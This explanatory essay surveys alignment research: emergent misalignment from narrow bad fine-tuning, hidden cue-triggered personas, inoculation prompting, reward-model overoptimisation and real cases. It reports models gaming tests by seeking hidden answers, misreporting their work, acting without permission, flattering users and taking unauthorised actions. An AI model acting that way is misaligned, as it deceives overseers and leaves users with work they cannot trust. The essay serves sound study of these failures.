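If nobody can inspect a model's motives directly, the next best evidence is whether its choices match what it says it values. Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover models' utility functions from their choices. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving some money or saving someone's life, using a set of 500 outcomes. They then fitted a utility to each outcome with the formula

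P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is one unit higher and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better, and their preferences were less often contradictory (for instance, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). In open-ended questions that didn't list the options, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. So models have something like a utility function, and it has some connection with what they choose in a different setting.

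The utility function implied by a model's choices isn't always one that people would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It is unlikely that anyone at OpenAI intended this, and a user who asked GPT-4o whether it valued some nationalities more than others would probably have heard that all lives matter equally.

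This complicates Barnett's idea of a model as a function that people can query, because two ways of asking about the same value give different answers. The method may exaggerate the inconsistency, since a model forced to choose can't reply that the two options are equally good. A habit of breaking ties in one direction could explain a preference for one life over another, but it would less easily explain a preference for one life over nine.

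Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared statements with choices more directly in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. Psychologists speak of a value-action gap when, for example, a person says the environment matters a great deal but flies abroad for every holiday. For each combination of 12 cultures, 11 social topics and 56 values from a standard list in psychology, the researchers had one action that followed the value and one that went against it, about 14,800 actions in all. In one task a model rated how far it agreed with the value in that setting, and in the other it chose between the two actions.

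The models' choices often didn't match the values they had stated, and the size of the gap varied a lot between models and settings. Some of this may be noise, since changes in wording can change a model's moral judgements. Some gaps are also reasonable. A person who values both honesty and kindness can tell a small lie to a dying friend without being a hypocrite.

Both studies used only hypothetical choices, so the models never had to give anything up. Even so, a developer who wants to know what a model will do with a customer's money would learn more from watching it use a test account than from asking it about honesty.

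## How small errors in post-training spread

Post-training data is never exactly what developers intended. Raters miss mistakes, sample answers contain bad advice, and some tasks give full marks for cheating. Even a few of these errors can do harm, because models generalise what they learn to other situations. In 2025, researchers discovered that a model trained to do one bad thing may start doing many others.

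### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. It also gave bad answers about 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026.

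The team also trained models on two control sets. The first paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it showed no broad misbehaviour. The second kept the insecure answers, but users now asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Models trained on this set also seemed not to misbehave broadly. Since the answers were the same, insecure code alone couldn't explain the spread. It also mattered that the model had given insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it.

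*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. GPT-4o's rate of bad answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Neither figure is a rate for everyday use, because the researchers had picked questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

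Developers are more likely to train a model on wrong advice by accident than on thousands of security flaws. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested the effects of wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, then trained copies of GPT-4o on each kind. In every field, training on wrong advice changed the model's behavior well outside that field, while training on correct advice did not. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

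Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, and they are harder for developers to find. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd answers, which the graders counted as incoherent rather than bad.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on text written by people instead of model-generated answers. This led to broad misbehaviour only when the training left the model slightly incoherent or the model was already slightly misaligned. That is reassuring about ordinary human error, since the most dramatic results came from training on thousands of deliberately wrong model answers.

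### Features inside the model

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, then strengthened each one to see what the model would do.

Ten features had the most control over bad behaviour, and the researchers called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the badly trained copies suppressed their misbehaviour. So the feature helps to cause the bad answers.

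Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving wrong answers in a narrow field. The model saw no wrong answers to copy, only a score for each of its own answers, yet it began to misbehave broadly. In its reasoning it sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character. A score contains very little information, so the researchers suggest that broad misbehaviour is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. Critics of the narrow target argument reason the same way about good behaviour, and the 20-bit calculation applies equally to both.

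Bad training weakens some features as well. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes one that is most active at the start of an assistant's reply and also responds to clear, practical explanations. Restoring it brought the rate of bad answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the other features that could repair a bad model had little effect when the researchers weakened them in a good one, so they seem to protect against misalignment more than they control whether it occurs.

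Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature caused a good model to give bad answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

A rival explanation is that bad training damages the model's ability to represent characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on insecure code gave answers clustered towards the top of the scale when they weren't assigned a character. Ordinary models didn't answer like that even when playing toxic characters. If this explanation is right, saying that the model is playing a villain describes some of its behaviour but not what went wrong inside it.

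### How far the damage can be undone

Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code by training it further on 200 good examples. The examples didn't have to be about the subject it had gone wrong on. That so little training repaired the model suggests that the original assistant was still largely intact.

The repair may not be complete, however. Dubiński and colleagues tested models with ordinary questions and then with versions that contained a cue from the bad training data. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% contained a poisonous ingredient, and every poisonous recipe was for fish. The model gave no bad answers to someone who was bored on a road trip. When the person was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were bad. The other tests show the same pattern:

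| Model and training | Bad answers, ordinary questions | Bad answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chats | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chats | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python. In the last row, it was a note that the answer was for a class. The result in that row weakens the original finding about the teaching set, at least for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o gave bad answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

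The third row is much more encouraging than the first two. Training on good data after the bad data removed nearly all the misbehaviour, with or without the cue. But mixing the good and bad data mostly hid the misbehaviour, and a developer who doesn't know that the data contained poisonous fish recipes has no reason to test the model with questions about fishing.

### Coding tasks that reward cheating

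In all these experiments, researchers deliberately taught the model something bad. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic instead studied a mistake that happens in ordinary training. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list, but the grader checks the program on only three lists. The model could earn full marks with a program that just stores the three correct answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

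MacDiarmid's team reported in November 2025 that when a model learned to exploit flaws like this in Anthropic's own training tasks, it also began to misbehave in other situations. Standard safety training on chats then stopped the misbehaviour in chats, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. This is the same problem as with the fishing trip, in training much closer to what developers do.

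The most effective remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that it was allowed to exploit the grader, which reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started to use this method, called inoculation prompting, when training its Claude models. Training still rewards the exploit, but the exploit no longer counts as misbehaviour because the model has permission to use it.

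Wang and colleagues got a milder result with real coding tasks that a model could exploit. They found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Their definition of misalignment required intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or unethical acts, so the two teams may have measured partly different things.

Inoculation can also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary ones. Each of the 90 answers was innocent by itself, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer. Without inoculation, models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training usually brought this rate close to zero, but it was nearly 100% when the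 researchers used the same instruction in testing. Even telling a model *never* to adopt an unexpected character sometimes triggered the same answer.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest reasons why Anthropic's result was better. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, and both reduced the hidden misbehaviour in Dubiński's experiments. On a different data set, for example, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's cut the rate of misbehaviour under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. Exploiting a grader may also be less closely associated with evil than adopting Hitler's persona is. None of Dubiński's experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how many hidden triggers Anthropic's method leaves.

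### A change of character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that permission matters so much because training changes which character a model plays. They think a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training should make the Assistant more like that character.

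The idea can be written as Bayes' rule:

P(C | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(C) × P(*y* | *x*, C)

Here C is a possible character, *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model starts out 99% confident that the Assistant is an honest programmer, with a 1% chance that it is a saboteur. An honest programmer leaves a serious flaw in one answer in 1,000, and a saboteur in one in two. A single flawed answer multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 500, from 1:99 to 500:99, which is a probability of about 83%. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would have supplied it, and the odds would have stayed at 1:99.

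These figures are made up, and gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the same calculation explains both the teaching set and inoculation. Marks and colleagues use the analogy that praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. The account also covers harmless cases, such as models that were trained to use archaic bird names and began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century.

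Models' internal activity provides some evidence too. The toxic persona feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another team found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed before post-training, when it represented helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make their account look better supported than it is.

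The results from Dubiński's mixed data don't fit the simplest version of the account. With the same made-up figures, a flawless answer is only twice as likely from the honest programmer as from the saboteur, so it takes about nine good answers to cancel out one bad one. On that account, a model trained on four good answers for every bad one should become a saboteur everywhere. Instead, GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions and many when given a cue. It seems to have learned to be one character in code and another elsewhere, which Dubiński and colleagues call "conditional personas".

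Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The network might only simulate the Assistant. Then developers would only have to make sure that this character has good intentions. Or the network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant because doing so serves those aims. The experiments on villains and permission test which character the model plays, so they are weak evidence against the second possibility.

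If the account is right, developers could introduce a training error through a well-meant instruction. Companies that don't want a chatbot to reveal its instructions could train it to answer "I can't say" or, less honestly, "I don't know". Marks and colleagues predict that training it to give the second answer would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

### Text about AI in the pretraining data

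Once post-training has taught a model that its character is an AI, the model can draw on everything it has read about AIs, including the murderous computer HAL 9000. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much this matters. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion words and pieces of words, changing only the text about AI. They removed most of that text for one model, and for two others they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

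They then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in the first column of figures but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, other situations |
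|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones affected behaviour in new situations. Even after all the models had gone through the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about bad AIs did somewhat better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model represents clearly. The harm did survive post-training when the researchers added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining.

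Choosing between two written options is a limited test, and these models were too small to carry out a complicated plan. Tice and colleagues could train each version only once, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks. The good examples made good choices more likely, but they didn't protect a model from emergent misalignment when the team later trained it on narrow bad data.

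### Automated repairs

If a small amount of bad training spreads, a small amount of good training might spread as well. The broadest test so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. They had AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. (An earlier Anthropic project, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had automated the repair of a few such faults.)

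Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. It repeated this for up to two days. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents hadn't been told about. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations the researchers used as a further check.

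Most of the methods built their training data from the model's own answers, which supports the idea that the good behaviour was already available and training only had to select it. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used simple templates and public datasets to build about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on these examples raised the early version's score on an audit of all ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The early version had already had some training in good behaviour, so its score wasn't due to the 2,400 examples alone.

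The comparison with human researchers is less informative than it sounds. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also did much worse on some faults. On flattery, the agents closed less than a third of the gap in runs that Chen and colleagues used to test their set-up.

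Two details count against the idea that improving one good behaviour improves all the others. When the agents trained against only one test of a fault, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests of that fault, so they needed several different tests to identify the right behaviour. Correcting one fault can also make another worse, so Chen and colleagues had to reject any method in the Claude experiment that significantly worsened one of the ten faults.

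All of this depends on having a test for the fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that where people can't easily check the work, automated research will contain undetected systematic errors, and many of its conclusions will be wrong for shared reasons. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to problems where the work is hard to check. They also didn't test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

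### Two readings of the same results

Optimists can take emergent misalignment as good news. A model that praises Nazis after being trained on insecure code must represent many kinds of bad behaviour as related. If good behaviour is related in the same way, developers only have to select a decent character, without conveying every item in human morality separately. On this reading the target is broad. The 200 examples that repaired Wang's model and the large effect of Tice's good documents both support this reading.

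Pessimists draw the opposite conclusion. If a model's behaviours are connected, an error in training one of them can change them all, and the error may look harmless, like an answer about a favourite composer. Developers may not notice the change, because the model behaves well until a cue appears. A broad target is less reassuring if a small mistake can lead the model to a different one.

Most of the pessimists' examples are obvious failures, though. A chatbot that recommends robbing a bank is easy to catch, and human writing is full of villains for it to imitate. The narrow target argument is more about an AI that seems decent but cares about something slightly different from what people care about. A character that is a little too eager for approval wouldn't need to resemble a villain, and the toxic persona feature might not reveal it.

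An experiment could separate the two readings if it used the kinds of errors that honest developers make. One team would post-train a capable model on mostly good data, with a small share of mistakes that careful raters had missed. A second team, which didn't know what the mistakes were, would repair the model with a fixed number of good examples. The model would then be trained for a long time with reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. Finally, the first team would look for misbehaviour in agent tasks where misbehaving would earn a higher score, using every cue it knew from the flawed data.

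The optimists would expect the mistakes to stay local or disappear, and the repair to improve even behaviour that the second team didn't think to test. The pessimists would expect the model to pass the second team's tests but still misbehave broadly when the first team supplies the cues. MacDiarmid's finding that up to 70% of the misbehaviour survived in agent tasks points towards the pessimists, and the 0.41% left after 10,000 good chats points towards the optimists. Neither experiment combined a repair by people who didn't know what the error was with long reinforcement learning afterwards.

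## What happens when a learned measure of approval is optimised hard

Barnett proposed making an AI care about the output of a function. Developers already do something close to this when they train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, so researchers can measure what happens to the answers as optimisation for those scores intensifies.

### A gold model in place of people

The classic experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

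The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n*. A language model writes *n* answers to a request, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. As *n* grows, the small model's score keeps rising, but the gold score rises, levels off and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation.

The gold score closely followed a simple formula:

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The number α measures how fast the answers improve at first, and β measures how fast the reward model's mistakes catch up. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in the training objective.)

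If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the improvement peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 5 and is gone at *d* = α/β = 10:

| *d* | Answers to choose from (*n*) | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10^43 | 0 |

These values of α and β are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. Generating 200 billion answers to one question is impractical, but reinforcement learning changes the model repeatedly, so it can move much further from the original. The best formula for reinforcement learning was R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*), with its own α and β. Under this formula, the improvement falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

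Larger reward models held up better under optimisation, as did those trained on more comparisons, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't overoptimise any more than one with 1.2 billion. That is mildly encouraging for developers who plan to train more capable models, but the experiment compared only two sizes. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

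If the reward model's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would only have risen more slowly. Its fall suggests extremal Goodhart, in which a measure that tracks the goal in ordinary cases stops tracking it in extreme ones. For example, longer answers might usually be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores, even when the answers are already far too long. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style among the results of optimising too hard.

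The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well.

### Why a low average error isn't enough

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A model has three possible answers to a request. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 90%, 60% and 40%. The reward model correctly scores the first answer above the second, so it seems to work. But it gives the third answer the highest score because of an irrelevant feature.

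As before, training multiplies the probability of an answer with score *r* by e^(*r*/λ), with λ as the weight of the KL penalty. A smaller λ means harder optimisation. With made-up scores of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, the results are:

| Penalty weight λ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 82% |
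| 0.02 | 14% | under 0.1% | 86% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 40% |

Mild optimisation mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is an improvement. Strong optimisation finds the mistake.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They compare a reward model's average error on its data with how far the behaviour it scores highest falls short of the best possible behaviour. A low enough average error guarantees a small shortfall, but how low it has to be depends on the rarest cases. If one in a million answers in the data is of a disastrous kind, the average error has to be around one in a million to rule out a large mistake about that kind of answer.

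For any fixed average error, however, some realistic data sets allow a reward model to have that error and still prefer terrible behaviour. Suppose the average error can be up to 1% of the reward scale, and there are 200 ways of behaving badly that don't overlap. At least one of them must make up no more than 0.5% of the data, no matter how developers collect it. A reward model could give that behaviour a perfect score, be right about everything else and still have an average error below 1%. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original.

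These worst-case results show that such a reward model can exist, but that is far from showing that training will produce one, as the networks that learned addition illustrated. Unlike in the addition case, a second process here searches for the reward model's mistakes.

The usual tests can miss such mistakes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy alone may not reveal whether a reward model will lead to overoptimisation. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that training a model on a reward changes which answers it gives, so the relevant error is the reward's error on the new answers, not the old ones.

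### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but not extremely rare.

Suppose a model starts giving answers that score above some huge number *t*, but only a fraction 10/*t* of the time. These answers raise its average score by at least 10. The KL cost depends on how rare they were in the original model. The table compares scores whose chance of exceeding *t* is 1/*t*³, which is a heavy tail, with scores that have a normal distribution of width 1:

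| Score threshold (*t*) | How often the model gives such an answer | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 0.15 nats | about 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 0.0003 nats | about 5 million nats |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for this strategy shrinks towards zero as *t* rises, so it is little deterrent. The model can earn a very high average score while giving its old answers 99.999% of the time. Those answers are no better than before, and the rest may have no merit apart from their high scores.

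"Catastrophic" is a technical term here, meaning that optimisation ends up achieving no more real value than no optimisation at all. The theorem doesn't imply that the few high-scoring answers are harmful, although they could be in an agent that acts in the world. It also shows only that such a strategy exists. Training might find a different one that earns a high score by giving better answers.

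Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and there is no limit to how good an answer can be, then weakening the penalty makes the answers better and better. Independence is the doubtful assumption. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about ordinary ones. If those errors are larger than the real differences in quality, the highest scores will go to ordinary answers that the model overrated by chance.

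To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 chatbot answers, and found that the scores were probably light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

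That is good news about the KL penalty, but light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't have made the gold score fall, as it did in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably weren't independent, because the features that make a reward model overrate an answer also tend to make the answer worse.

Developers can avoid heavy tails altogether by capping the reward, but a cap can also remove distinctions that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares. Financial gains and losses really are heavy-tailed, so an AI with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

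### How accurate reward models are now

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent benchmark. For most of its 1,865 requests, a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best of the more than 100 reward models tested scored 84.1% overall. It scored over 96% on safety but only 66.3% on judging whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

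Scores on the original RewardBench are much higher. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists models scoring roughly 87% to 94%. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 93.1% on the old benchmark and 73.1% on the new one. Some of the difference is due to the format, since the old benchmark offers two answers instead of four. A model that picks the right answer over one wrong answer 93.1% of the time would pick it over three wrong answers about 81% of the time if the comparisons were independent, so harder questions probably account for the other 8 points or so.

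A high score doesn't guarantee good training. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicted best-of-*n* results well, but that reinforcement learning could go badly wrong if the reward model and the language model came from different families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants, found a weaker connection. The rank correlation between its scores and the results of training was 0.37 for reinforcement learning and 0.26 for best-of-*n*, and two rival benchmarks did worse. (On another measure of ranking, it scored above 0.9 for both.)

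Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the improvement can never exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)})

where σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm.

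Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly with more data. If *p* is 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow an improvement of up to about 4.2σ, and 30 million allow about 5.2σ. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore raises the limit by less than a quarter. The theory assumes that the quality of one answer can't be inferred from the quality of another, much as Marklund's theorem does for outcomes. Real reward models do generalise, but the square root of the logarithm still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

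This result suggests that collecting more ratings will not make a reward model safe for unlimited optimisation, but that developers can still get a moderate improvement if they stop early enough.

More capable models may also exploit a flawed measure more effectively. In *Fidelity Regret* (2026), language models proposed designs, a simulator scored them, and a more accurate simulator then judged them. Over five rounds of refinement, a measure of how far the designs fell short rose from 0.60 to 0.74, but only when the models could see the first simulator's scores. Claude Opus 4.5 fell short by 0.053 more than the smaller Haiku 4.5, though the margin of error nearly reached zero. This is indirect evidence about reward models because the flawed measure was a simulator rather than a learned model of approval. It suggests that Gao's finding about model size may not hold for models that can study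 their scores and adapt.

### Flattery, cheating and exceeded authority

The best-known failure in a product was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

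A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the sycophancy, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." OpenAI uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. If this explanation is right, a more accurate reward model might not have helped. People do give a thumbs-up to flattery, so even a model that predicted their ratings perfectly could have rewarded it. Gao's experiment leaves this problem out, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

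Newer cases involve agents. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some tasks the model tried to find the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. Its estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

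In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than before, which was an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. An agent that gives up less easily completes more tasks, but it may complete some of them by ignoring the limits on how to do them.

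These agent cases are weaker evidence about learned approval than the GPT-4o update. A program usually calculates the score in tasks like METR's, and none of these accounts establishes which part of training caused the behaviour. METR notes that the wording of its instructions could also affect how often a model cheats. But the cases fit the pattern of a capable model finding ways to score well that the score's designers didn't want.

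Anthropic was less worried about Claude Opus 5.5, whose misalignment risk it rated as low in September 2026. Anthropic was judging its own product, and a low risk rating doesn't mean that a model always behaves well, since one that sometimes misbehaves may pose little risk if people watch it closely. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.

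### Stopping early, retraining and adding checks

Developers don't have to keep optimising a reward model until the answers get worse. In Gao's experiments, stopping near the peak gold score would have kept nearly all the benefit. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It made the gold score settle sooner but didn't improve the score at a given distance from the original model.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could watch the gold score fall, but developers of a real product see only the reward model's score, which keeps rising. They can pay people to rate new answers during training, which works as long as people can recognise a worse answer. Aouad and colleagues propose letting the KL divergence grow in line with ln(*p*M). This rule needs no gold score, but nobody knows *p* for a real set of requests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)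 describes other options, including reshaping the reward and watching for early signs of overoptimisation.

Developers can also collect ratings of the new answers and retrain the reward model, so that it learns about its mistakes before training exploits them any further. If they do this *k* times at equal intervals, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*)

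Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. With a single reward model, the improvement peaks at about 1.4, when *d* is 2.7, and falls to zero when *d* is 7.4. With four reward models used in succession, the improvement is about 5.1 when *d* is 7.4. However, Gao and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that each round works as well as the first, and they didn't test it. Retraining also can't correct a mistake that the raters share, such as a liking for flattery.

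The reply's third point is that developers don't rely on one measure. If three checks each miss 10% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, only one bad answer in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same answers, one in ten still gets through. Reward models built from similar pretrained models and similar ratings are likely to share many of their mistakes. And if developers train a model to pass all three checks, the checks in effect become a single, better proxy, which the model can still overoptimise.

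A check is therefore most useful if training doesn't optimise against it. METR praises OpenAI for not training models on whether their written reasoning looks good, because that would put pressure on them to hide their intentions. It regards GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour as partly reassuring for a similar reason. If OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating, it would probably also catch more serious problems, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

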